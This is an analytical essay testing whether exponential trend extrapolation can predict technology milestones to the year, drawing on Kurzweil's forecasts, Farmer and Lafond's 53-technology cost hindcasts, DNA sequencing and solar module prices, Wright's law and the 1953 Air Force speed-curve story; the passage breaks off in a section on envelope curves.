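# Can exponential trends predict technology to the year?

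## The claim, and what predicting to the year requires

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will do, what they will cost, and when. One common method is trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of some quantity and extends it beyond the last data point. For many technologies the curve is an exponential trend, meaning the quantity grows or declines by a constant percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Because some of these trends have lasted for decades, some forecasters believe it is possible to know almost to the year what technology will be able to do.

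The most prominent of them is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and has been making forecasts with specific dates since the 1980s.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2006) made the claim in its strongest form in a talk. He said that if someone asked him what a MIPS of computing (the capacity to carry out a million instructions per second) would cost in 2010, or what sequencing one base pair of DNA would cost in 2012, he could give a figure and it was "likely to be correct". Kurzweil (2005), in *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, used nearly the same words before the Council on Foreign Relations, and added that he could use his models to look ten and even twenty years ahead. As worded, the statement is a claim about what his method can do. It names measures and years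 but gives no figure or margin of error, so nobody could judge it right or wrong.

The method rests on Kurzweil's argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology is an evolutionary process in which engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so improvement compounds. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which makes the growth rate itself rise. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

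Kurzweil limits this claim. In the 2005 talk, he said he could not tell whether Google's stock would be higher or lower in three years, or which wireless standard would come next. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) gives the general rule that the price-performance and capacity of information technology are predictable, but which project, company or technical standard will win in the market is not. The law also covers only information technologies. He wrote that critics who ask why men's razors have not gone from four blades to eight have missed the point, because shavers "are not (yet) an information technology". The "yet" makes it rather easy to change which technologies count.

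Kurzweil uses an analogy with gases to explain how chaotic competition among thousands of firms can produce a smooth line. The laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of trillions of molecules very precisely, even though nobody can predict the path of one. But averaging removes errors only when the errors are independent, and companies in one industry share suppliers, customers and physical limits. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil mentions a rival explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who held that Moore's law is a set of industry expectations and goals. On that view the line is smooth because every firm is working toward the same target, and progress would slow for all of them at once when the industry could no longer afford it. Both explanations fit the smooth past trend, but only Kurzweil's gives a reason to expect the same rate in twenty years.

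### From doublings to dates

Kurzweil (2006), for example, recalled that when he was writing his first book in 1985, the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had grown from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000 at yearly intervals. Its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, was one year. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so ten years of this growth would turn 10,000 nodes into about 10 million, and he forecast a worldwide network for the mid-1990s.

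On an ordinary graph tall enough to show 10 million nodes, the first five years of that growth would lie in the bottom 3 percent and look almost flat. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so the ten doublings become equal steps and the exponential trend becomes a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler.

A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every T years equals x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. Suppose a capability will arrive when the quantity reaches a threshold X. Reaching X takes n = log₂(X/x₀) doublings, or nT years.

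Any percentage error in T therefore produces the same percentage error in the wait. Had the ARPANET's true doubling time been 1.1 years, it would have reached 10 million nodes after eleven years instead of ten. The predicted date would have been wrong by only one year, but in year ten the network would have had about 5.5 million nodes, a little over half the number forecast. In general, an error of a factor of two in the level shifts the date by only one doubling time. Dates become harder to predict as the lead time, the interval between making a forecast and the date it names, gets longer. To be right within a year, a forecaster has to know the doubling time to within 10 percent at a lead time of ten years and to within 5 percent at twenty.

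Five percent is a demanding standard, as Kurzweil's own figures illustrate. In 2005 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the price-performance of computing was doubling every year. Nearly two decades later, he reported in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is 13.5 doublings. If these took the eighteen years to 2023, where the book's graph ends, the doubling time was about sixteen months. With yearly doubling, computing would have reached the same level in early 2019. The trend continued, its line on the logarithmic graph stayed roughly straight, and Kurzweil could write that things were on schedule, but a date predicted from the 2005 rate would have been more than four years too early.

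Uncertainty about the threshold also makes the predicted date uncertain. If a forecaster does not know whether a capability needs a given amount of computing or ten times as much, the difference is 3.3 doublings. That moves the date by 6.6 years when the doubling time is two years, and by 13 months when it is four months. Uncertainty this large is common. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the computation needed to emulate a human brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, while Kurzweil (2006) put it at 10¹⁶ and called his figure a little more conservative. This hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which take 6.6 years at one doubling a year and nearly nine years at one every sixteen months. Fitting the curve more carefully does not reduce this error, because the error comes from the threshold.

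### When the curve bends

Few quantities can double forever. Many follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T))

K is the ceiling, T is the doubling time at the start, and m is the date of the inflection point, when growth starts to slow. At that date N is half of K. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so N(t) is almost the same as K · 2^((t − m)/T), a plain exponential. A forecaster with early data would fit and extend that exponential.

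That exponential reaches a share p of the ceiling when 2^((t − m)/T) equals p. The logistic curve reaches the same share when that expression equals p/(1 − p), which happens T · log₂(1/(1 − p)) later.

| Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay in doubling times | Delay if T is two years | Delay if T is four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 4 months | under 3 weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 2 years | 4 months |
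| 90% | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 13 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 13 years | 27 months |
| above 100% | never reached | never reached | never reached |

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, then bends and levels off at a ceiling. At 10 percent of the ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the original exponential, a gap too small to see on a logarithmic graph with a few scattered data points. A forecaster can therefore ignore the bend if the target is a tenth of the ceiling, but a target just above the ceiling will never be reached. These cases are hard to tell apart in advance, because a long straight run of data, which makes a trend look most trustworthy, contains almost no information about where the trend will stop. The forecaster has to get the ceiling from somewhere else, such as physics or the size of a market.

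Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, wrote that each paradigm, his word for a particular approach such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. He claims that when one paradigm levels off another begins, and that the chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until smaller ones could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios, and computer makers adopted them. This pattern is a good reason to doubt that progress in computing will end because one technique is running out, but it is less helpful for predicting dates. For the exponential trend to stay on schedule, the successor has to be ready on time and improve at about the old rate. If it comes three years late, every later date on the trend moves back by three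 years.

A trend can also change speed without approaching a ceiling. A regime change is a lasting change in a trend's rate, up or down, because what drives it has changed. Kurzweil's history of computing contains at least two. A forecaster in 1950 who had seen computing speed per dollar double every three years, and extrapolated from that, would have predicted the tenth doubling from then for 1980. On Kurzweil's figures, eight of those doublings had happened by 1966. If yearly doubling began at once, the other two were complete by 1968, twelve years ahead of the forecast.

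DNA sequencing, the second example in the 2006 statement, went through a change of this kind at about the time Kurzweil was speaking. He has often said that the cost per base pair halved every year, but the prices he quoted in 2005, $10 in 1990 and about a penny fifteen years later, imply a halving every eighteen months. An article in MIT Technology Review extended that slower pace and projected a cost of $32,000 for a person's whole genome by 2020. Physics Today (2010) then estimated from a handful of data points that the cost seemed to be falling tenfold a year, which would shorten the projected thousandfold drop from fifteen years to three. That rate cannot have lasted, because Kurzweil puts the total fall between 2005 and 2023 at about 99.997 percent, or roughly 33,000-fold, which is far less than eighteen years of tenfold drops would produce. The fall was still about eight times what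 halving every eighteen months would have given, so a forecaster who relied on the older rate would have been too pessimistic by between four and five years.

### Trend, level and capability

People who say that exponential trends make technology predictable usually have more than one claim in mind. The first is that the trend will continue, with computing per dollar doubling at about the present rate. The second is that computing per dollar will reach level X in year Y, which requires the first claim and an accurate doubling time. The third is that capability Z will exist in year Y, which also requires that level X be the right threshold for Z and that nothing else Z needs be missing by then.

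Kurzweil went through all of them in one answer in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a transcript from the radio programme Science Friday. The host asked why he had been right about artificial intelligence when others had not. He replied that he had a graph of the price-performance of computation, which formed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He had estimated that matching human beings would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that this would happen in 2029. He had said in 1999 that a computer would be able to do anything a human can do by 2029. The Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he still expects human-level AI around 2029.

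In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware and software. He said that by 2019 $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, enough to simulate a human brain, and he considered this pretty uncontroversial. He found it a more interesting question whether the software would exist, and he allowed until 2029 for it because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and researchers had already modelled about twenty regions of the brain. He still gave 2029 in the 2024 radio interview, but his argument had changed, with the hardware threshold and the capability now falling in the same year rather than a decade apart.

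The hardware step can also fail by itself, even if the trend continues. The latest value he gave on Science Friday was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is about 1/74 of the level he had expected by 2019, although the trend had continued throughout. The comparison is rough because the two interviews may not count calculations or dollars the same way. A hardware miss doesn't settle whether the prediction about the capability is wrong too. Programmers may find methods that need much less computation than a brain does, or they may have enough computation and not know how to use it.

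Kurzweil has noticed that the steps differ in reliability. In *Why do we need predictions?*, Kurzweil (2010) wrote that his forecasts had been more accurate the closer he stayed to price-performance and capacity. That is his judgment of his own record, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring of his predictions "difficult and contentious", but the arithmetic would lead us to expect the same pattern. His observation also narrows the claim a good deal. The 2006 statement about MIPS and base pairs is entirely of the second kind, a prediction of a level in a given year, while predictions of what technology will be able to do are of the third.

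### What counts as year-precise

A forecasting method is year-precise if the forecaster fixes each date in advance, states a range of at most one year either side, and is right as often as claimed.

A prediction to the year has to fix both the date and the threshold in advance. Someone who decides afterwards what "human-level" or "commonly used" meant can defend almost any predicted year. The range also has to be narrow, because a forecaster who makes it wide enough will nearly always be right. The predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book were for whole decades, as he pointed out in 2010 when he counted some that were still a few years away as "essentially correct". That may be fair to the book, but predictions for whole decades cannot show precision to the year.

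The date error is the gap between the predicted and the actual year, so early arrivals count as errors too. In the 2005 talk, Kurzweil said he had projected a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 2013, and that Japan had just announced two projects to reach that level by 2010. He offered this as a sign that his forecasts are, if anything, too cautious. If the Japanese machines had arrived in 2010, the date error would have been three years, the same as if they had arrived in 2016.

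"As often as claimed" means that if a forecaster gives ten date ranges and is 90 percent sure of each, about nine should contain the actual date. One correct forecast is little evidence of accuracy, and even ten forecasts are a weak test, because a forecaster whose 90 percent ranges are well calibrated will still get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time. "Likely to be correct" gives no percentage, but it implies at least a probability of more than half.

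Every result has to include the lead time and the doubling time. Predicting the level of a steady trend one year ahead is easy, and the dispute is about predicting it twenty years ahead. The doubling time determines how far off the predicted level can be while the date is still right to within a year. If a quantity doubles every two years, the forecaster can misjudge its level by a factor of only about 1.4 in either direction. If it doubles every four months, the forecaster can be off by a factor of eight.

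## Cost forecasts tested on 53 technologies

Kurzweil supports his claim with trends he picked himself. A fairer test would take many technologies, extend each trend from every possible year in its past, and compare the results with what happened next. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, both at the University of Oxford, did this for costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They chose costs because they had yearly figures for many technologies and could compare them with one another. Their test therefore covers whether a cost will reach a given level in a given year, but not what anyone will be able to do with the technology at that point.

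### The data and the model

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and dropped 13 in which costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They class 39 of the remaining 53 as chemicals, such as polystyrene, ammonia and aluminium. The others include transistors, hard disks, solar modules, wind turbines, DNA sequencing, beer and milk. The shortest series covers eight years and the longest, milk, covers 79.

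Each rate is a yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. Small rates are close to percentages, so 0.10 means that costs fall by about 10 percent a year. Higher rates differ more from percentages, so 0.50 is a fall of 39 percent a year and 0.84 is a fall of 57 percent. The rate is 0.12 or less in 48 of the 53 series. The other five are laser diodes, memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing, with rates between 0.36 and 0.84.

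The usual way to extend an exponential trend is to fit a straight line through all the points on a logarithmic graph. This assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, a model in which the logarithm of each year's cost equals the previous year's value plus an average change (the drift) and a random shock. If a shortage makes a component 20 percent more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20 percent.

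A forecast from this model starts at the latest cost and falls at the average rate of the past m years. It can be wrong for two reasons. The first is future shocks. If yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, which Farmer and Lafond treat as the technology's volatility, their total over t years has a standard deviation of K√t. This standard deviation grows more slowly than t because good and bad years partly cancel.

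The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only m yearly changes, and that estimate has a standard error of K/√m. Because the same mistaken rate applies in every future year, this part of the error grows in direct proportion to t. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the typical error in the logarithm of the cost:

error in log cost ≈ K · √(t + t²/m)

The t stands for future shocks and the t²/m for the uncertain drift, which is the larger term once the lead time exceeds the number of past changes. In a 20-year forecast based on five past changes, the shocks contribute 20 to the sum under the root and the drift contributes 80. With 37 past changes, the drift would contribute only about 11.

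### How well the formula matched the hindcasts

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by applying it to past data only and comparing the forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond went through each series year by year, estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts. They used a short window because many of the series are short, and a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to check.

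Most of these forecasts come from technologies with long data series. Judging by the lengths of the series, milk accounts for 1,270 forecasts, nearly a fifth of the total, and DNA sequencing for 28. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally would not change the overall pattern.

The errors grew with lead time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that when costs fall unusually fast one year, they tend to do so again the next. Shocks that come in runs cancel out less, so costs drift further from the trend. The extended model adds a parameter, θ, that sets how much of one year's shock carries over into the next.

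With θ at 0.63, the model matched the average squared error well at nearly every lead time. After Farmer and Lafond rescaled the errors by the size the model predicts, the errors from all the technologies also fell close to a single bell-shaped distribution. This is impressive for a model that uses no information about how the technologies are made. However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted these errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors at short lead times. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

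The paper's best evidence for trend extrapolation is that errors shrank when Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from four past changes to sixteen, roughly as they would if each technology had a constant drift. If rates of progress changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. There are signs that costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast at lead times above eleven years, but few of the series are long enough to test this.

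### From cost errors to date errors

Farmer and Lafond report errors in cost. Converting them into date errors takes one more step, which is not in their paper but is simple arithmetic on their parameters. If costs fall at a yearly rate r, an error in log cost moves the date of any threshold by that error divided by r:

date error ≈ (K/r) · √(t + t²/m)

For transistors, the rate r is 0.50, K is 0.24, and there are 37 past changes. One standard deviation of the date error is therefore about half a year for a threshold one year ahead, and 1.7 years for a threshold ten years ahead. For DNA sequencing, r is 0.84, K is 0.83, and there are 12 past changes, so one standard deviation is 2.6 years for a threshold five years ahead. The table gives one standard deviation, in years, for these and four other series, using the basic formula without autocorrelation.

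| Series | Yearly rate | K | Past changes | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

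The actual date should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast about 68 percent of the time. For transistors, one standard deviation is no more than a year for forecasts up to almost four years ahead. A forecaster who wants to be right 90 percent of the time needs a range 1.6 times as wide, which for transistors stays within a year either side only up to about a year and a half ahead. Autocorrelation barely changes the standard deviation one year ahead, but with θ at 0.63 it raises the ten-year standard deviation for transistors from 1.7 years to 2.3.

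Uncertainty about the rate of change would often be enough by itself to put the predicted date off by more than a year. For solar modules, the standard error after 33 yearly changes is 26 percent of the rate, far above the 10 percent limit for predicting a date ten years away to within a year. For transistors it is 8 percent, which would be just small enough if there were no further shocks.

Dividing by the rate treats early and late arrivals as equally likely, which is reasonable only when the date error is small compared with the lead time. Farmer and Lafond give an example of how lopsided the range can become. They imagine a competitor to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. Their central forecast has solar catching up after about eleven years, in 2024. If the competitor's price is completely steady, then with their parameters the chance that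 solar is cheaper is one in six by 2019, five years before the central date, and does not reach five in six until about 2037, thirteen years after it.

### Faster trends are noisier

Because a given error in level costs less time on a fast trend, one might expect the fastest trends to give the most precise dates. This would be right if fast and slow technologies had equally large shocks, but they don't. Farmer and Lafond found that K rises with the rate, and fitted a straight line to the relationship:

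K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 · r

Dividing both sides by r gives the noise in years, 0.76 + 0.02/r, which is 0.96 at a rate of 0.10 and 0.80 at 0.50. A trend five times as fast therefore has a date error only about a sixth smaller. On this line, the date error for a typical fast series exceeds one year in less than two years. The cost of geothermal electricity fell by only 5 percent a year, but so evenly that it would have given dates about as precise as those for transistors.

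The line explains 87 percent of the variation in K, but because so few series are fast, its slope depends heavily on five points. Transistors and hard disks lie well below the line, and DNA sequencing lies well above it. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve on logarithmic scales, which fits somewhat worse. On that curve, a trend with a rate of 0.50 has a date error more than a third smaller than one with a rate of 0.10. The date error for a typical fast series would then stay within a year for about two and a half years. On either fit, faster trends have slightly smaller date errors, but the difference is much less than one would expect from doubling times alone.

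Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that whatever speeds up improvement also makes the fluctuations larger.

### Solar modules since 2013

The paper also forecasts the price of solar modules after 2013. Modules are the panels without the mounting, wiring and labour that go into a solar plant. In 2013 dollars, a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond used the rate of 0.10 and the K of 0.15 from the table, with θ at 0.63, and expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year. They estimated a chance of about 5 percent that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

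Their parameters imply a central forecast for 2024 of $0.27 a watt, and about a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.13 and $0.59. Figures for whole plants give only a rough estimate of the actual price. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* gives the average cost of a complete solar installation in 2024 as $708 per kilowatt, citing the International Renewable Energy Agency. According to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar Market Faces Pressure; Long-Term Growth Intact*, the research firm BloombergNEF puts modules at about 30 percent of system costs worldwide. Together these figures imply a module price of about $0.21 a watt, or $0.16 in 2013 dollars if prices in general rose by a third.

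The forecast did well on cost. The actual price was about 40 percent below the central figure and comfortably inside the range. But the central forecast, made eleven years ahead, would not have reached $0.16 until about 2029, so modules reached that price roughly five years early. The $0.16 is a crude estimate because the module share and the total plant cost come from different sources. Even if modules made up 40 percent of the cost of a plant, the price would still have been more than two years ahead of the forecast.

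Part of the gap may be due more to the market than to technology. In 2024 manufacturers had far more capacity than they could use and sold modules at or below production cost, according to BloombergNEF figures in pv magazine USA's *Global utility-scale solar levelized cost of electricity to decline 2% in 2025* (2025). Prices that low may not last. PV Tech later reported that Chinese module prices rose in the first half of 2026. The central forecast for that year was $0.22 in 2013 dollars. A forecaster who relies on prices has to predict gluts and shortages as well as engineering progress.

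Module prices have also become a less useful guide to the cost of solar electricity. When modules make up 30 percent of a plant's cost, halving their price lowers the total by only 15 percent. Dardour and Zamora (2026), reporting IRENA's figures for 2025, put the average cost of electricity from new solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour. By their account, this cost had begun to stabilise after more than a decade of steep declines, and they expected it to fall more slowly up to 2035. Farmer and Lafond had warned that the other costs of a solar plant were falling more slowly than module prices, but they didn't forecast the full cost because they lacked consistent historical data.

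### DNA sequencing and the break of 2008

The solar forecast missed the date even though the trend broadly continued, but in DNA sequencing the trend itself broke. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the whole record up to May 2022. The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $95.3 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, halving roughly every twenty months. The yearly falls varied, but nothing in the record up to then suggested that the rate was about to change.

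Within the next year the cost fell to $342,502, and by October 2011 it was $7,743. A forecaster who had extended the 2001–2007 trend would have missed every later milestone by eight years or more:

| Cost per genome | Date on the 2001–2007 trend | First recorded at or below this cost | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | October 2017 | October 2009 | 8 |
| $10,000 | March 2023 | October 2011 | 11 |
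| $1,000 | August 2028 | November 2019 | 9 |

The cause was a new kind of machine. Until October 2007 the centres used instruments based on the Sanger method, which reads DNA in fairly long stretches. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* dates the switch to second-generation machines, most of which read much shorter stretches, to January 2008. From October 2007 to January 2010 the cost fell by a factor of 153, or about nine each year, so the tenfold yearly fall that Physics Today estimated in 2010 was nearly right for that short period.

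Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome halved about every five months. Extending that new rate from 2011 would have led to an error in the other direction, putting the $1,000 genome around the end of 2012, seven years too soon. The cost moved between about $4,000 and $6,600 from April 2012 to April 2015, and fell towards $1,000 only after the centres adopted another new machine.

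The random-walk formula would have given almost no warning of the break. From the six yearly changes up to October 2007, a forecaster would have estimated K at about 0.18 and expected the cost to fall by about a third in the following year. It fell by a factor of 21. That miss is about thirteen times the formula's standard deviation for a one-year forecast, which should almost never happen under this model. K is as high as 0.83 in Farmer and Lafond's data because their series runs to 2013 and includes the break, so their ranges for DNA sequencing are realistic only because they use data that a forecaster in 2007 didn't have.

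Farmer and Lafond checked whether extreme shocks are more common than their bell-shaped distribution allows, and found little evidence that they are. But they pooled errors across all the technologies, so a few enormous misses among the 28 sequencing forecasts have little effect on the result. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Even if that is true across the 53 technologies, it may be little help to someone who needs a date for one of them.

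The meaning of the measure also changed in 2008. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost of raw sequence by the number of times the machine has to read each part of the genome. It assumed six readings for the Sanger machines and thirty for most of the new ones, which read shorter stretches that are harder to piece together. Since 2008 it has also assumed that researchers already have a reference genome to compare the results with. The cost excludes interpreting the sequence, so a $1,000 genome on this curve includes much less than a medical test would.

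### Which trends enter the sample

How often a forecaster should expect a break like this depends on which technologies are counted. The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity. Leaving these out was reasonable for their purpose, since they were studying technologies that improve. But they used each full series to decide whether it was improving, and a forecaster at the time would not have had the later data. In the early years of nuclear power, a forecaster could not have known that its cost would not improve. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

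This selection probably distorts date forecasts more than it does the error formula. A random walk can describe a cost with no downward drift, such as the price of oil, but the rate in the date formula is then close to zero and the date error grows without limit, so no year is a sensible forecast. Leaving out such series makes technology look easier to date than it would have looked in advance. The improving series are not a random sample either, because Farmer and Lafond included whatever data they could find.

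AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for sudden jumps in technological progress. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. Its review of 37 technological trends, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), reported ten events that clearly brought more than a century's progress at once and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years' progress. Someone who extended the old trend would have predicted the level reached by a ten-year jump at least ten years too late.

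Dividing 15 by 37 would not give the chance that a technology will jump, because one trend can contain several jumps. AI Impacts also mostly picked cases that looked likely to contain one, as its *Discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges. Its sample leans towards jumps, while Farmer and Lafond's leans towards steady improvement, so the true frequency is presumably somewhere in between.

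Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the trend. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential trends in the size of the Royal Navy's largest class of warships between 1637 and 1876, and found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in one measure of size and six in another. With a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, none of the jumps exceeded ten years. A forecaster who knew in advance to use that curve would have done much better, but most would naturally have chosen an exponential.

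### Wright's law

It may be better to extrapolate costs from cumulative production than from time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship, called Wright's law or the experience curve, is an appealing explanation for falling costs because people and firms learn by making things. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production.

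*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law against the simple exponential trend on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier study. It left out DNA sequencing for lack of production data. The two methods made very similar errors, usually in the same direction. Wright's law came out only slightly ahead, even though the test gave it a large advantage by supplying the actual production in every future year, which no real forecaster would know.

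Cumulative production usually grows exponentially, and the ups and downs of single years hardly affect it because it adds up all past output. If it grows at a steady rate, the constant fall in cost per doubling of production in Wright's law becomes the constant fall per year in Moore's law, so the two laws give the same forecast. For solar, Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production grew at a log rate of 0.318 a year and that log cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives 0.121, the same as the rate they measured directly from the costs.

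A few more years of data can move a forecast date by more than two years. Farmer and Lafond had used a rate of 0.10 for solar. The directly measured rate, based on 41 years of data instead of 34, is 0.121. The difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, but it shortens the time modules need to fall to a quarter of their price from almost fourteen years to eleven and a half.

To get a date from Wright's law, one first has to predict when production will reach a given level, which can be harder than predicting the cost. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90 percent range for the world's yearly solar generation in 2050, and the top of that range is sixteen times the bottom. The researchers behind these methods do not offer single dates. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of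 their work on time-series models. A summary of the same title from INET Oxford, the institute where they did that work, describes the rates of progress in many technologies as persistent enough for forecasting. It also describes methods for measuring the uncertainty.

Wright's law matters more to someone who can influence production. If making more solar modules makes them cheaper, a government can subsidise solar power to make it reach a given price sooner, and extending the old trend in time would predict too late a date. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this causal link. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so the same curve could appear even if production had no effect on cost.

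## The speed of travel and the first satellites

Speed is closer to being a capability than the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied. A vehicle above the atmosphere can stay in orbit if it travels at about 17,400 mph, so predicting when vehicles will reach that speed is nearly the same as predicting the date of the first satellite. According to an often-repeated story, the US Air Force correctly predicted this date from a graph.

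Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gives a popular version of the story in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, on his blog The Technium. In 1953 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research wanted to know what kinds of aircraft to fund for the decades ahead. Its staff plotted speed records since the Wright brothers and extended the curve, which reached orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Kelly adds that none of the technology existed in 1953, and that even optimists expected no Moon landing before 2000.

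### Where the story comes from

Kelly quotes *The Spike*, by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. The earliest known account is by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, part of an essay in *Analog* magazine in 1961. Stine says members of the office drew the curve in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force "should get moving". He says they used it to predict orbital speed for late 1957 and, shortly afterwards, escape velocity, the speed of about 25,000 mph needed to leave the Earth. If his account is right, the second date was good too, because the Soviet probe Luna 1 left for the Moon in January 1959.

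No known document from 1953 supports any of this. Stine was writing more than three years after Sputnik. He worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the office, and may have heard the story from him. The chart in Kelly's post is labeled "Martino72-43", so it probably dates from 1972. The officers' original chart may survive in Air Force archives, but until someone finds it, nobody can check which vehicles they plotted, what kind of curve they drew, or whether 1957 was the only date they gave.

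### Which curve gives 1957

The speeds in the two accounts are enough to calculate what a plain exponential trend would have predicted. Each row of the table extrapolates to 17,400 mph, using the doubling time between an early speed and a speed from the early 1950s.

| Source of speeds | First point | Last point | Doubling time | Orbital speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, from the Wrights' first flight | 4 mph in 1903 | 755 mph in 1953 | 6.7 years | 1983 |
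| Kelly, from two years later | 37 mph in 1905 | 755 mph in 1953 | 11.1 years | 2003 |
| Stine | 30 mph in 1903 | Mach 2, about 1,300 mph, in 1952 | 9.0 years | 1986 |

All three dates are at least 25 years too late. Stine recalled that science-fiction writers, himself included, had used a straight exponential and generally expected space flight around 1975. Speed had doubled every nine years for half a century, but getting from Mach 2 in 1952 to orbital speed in late 1957 required it to double about every eighteen months.

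Stine knew that an exponential was too slow. He wrote that the points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, so the growth rate itself was rising. The simplest curve with this property is a hyperbola:

speed = C / (T − t)^k

Here t is the year, C and k are constants, and T is the year in which speed becomes infinite. If the curve has to pass through Stine's two aircraft speeds and reach orbital speed in October 1957, k is about 1.9 and T is about 1960. This hyperbola gives the right year for Sputnik only by predicting infinite speed about two years later. A forecaster could choose a gentler curve, but the predicted date would then depend largely on that choice. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight models for aircraft alone.

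The prediction's accuracy also depends on switching from crewed to uncrewed vehicles, since the aircraft on the curve had pilots and Sputnik did not. Yuri Gagarin became the first person to reach orbital speed in April 1961, which would make the date error three and a half years. If uncrewed vehicles count, the curve should also include the German V-2 missile, which flew at about 3,500 mph in 1944. Rockets would then have been much faster than aircraft well before 1953.

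### The envelope curve

Stine's own curve covered walking, running, horses, ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets. He noticed that the speed of each new kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off near a practical limit, while the next kind went faster. Forecasters call a line drawn along the tops of such overlapping S-curves an envelope curve. Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist, promoted the method in the 1960s.

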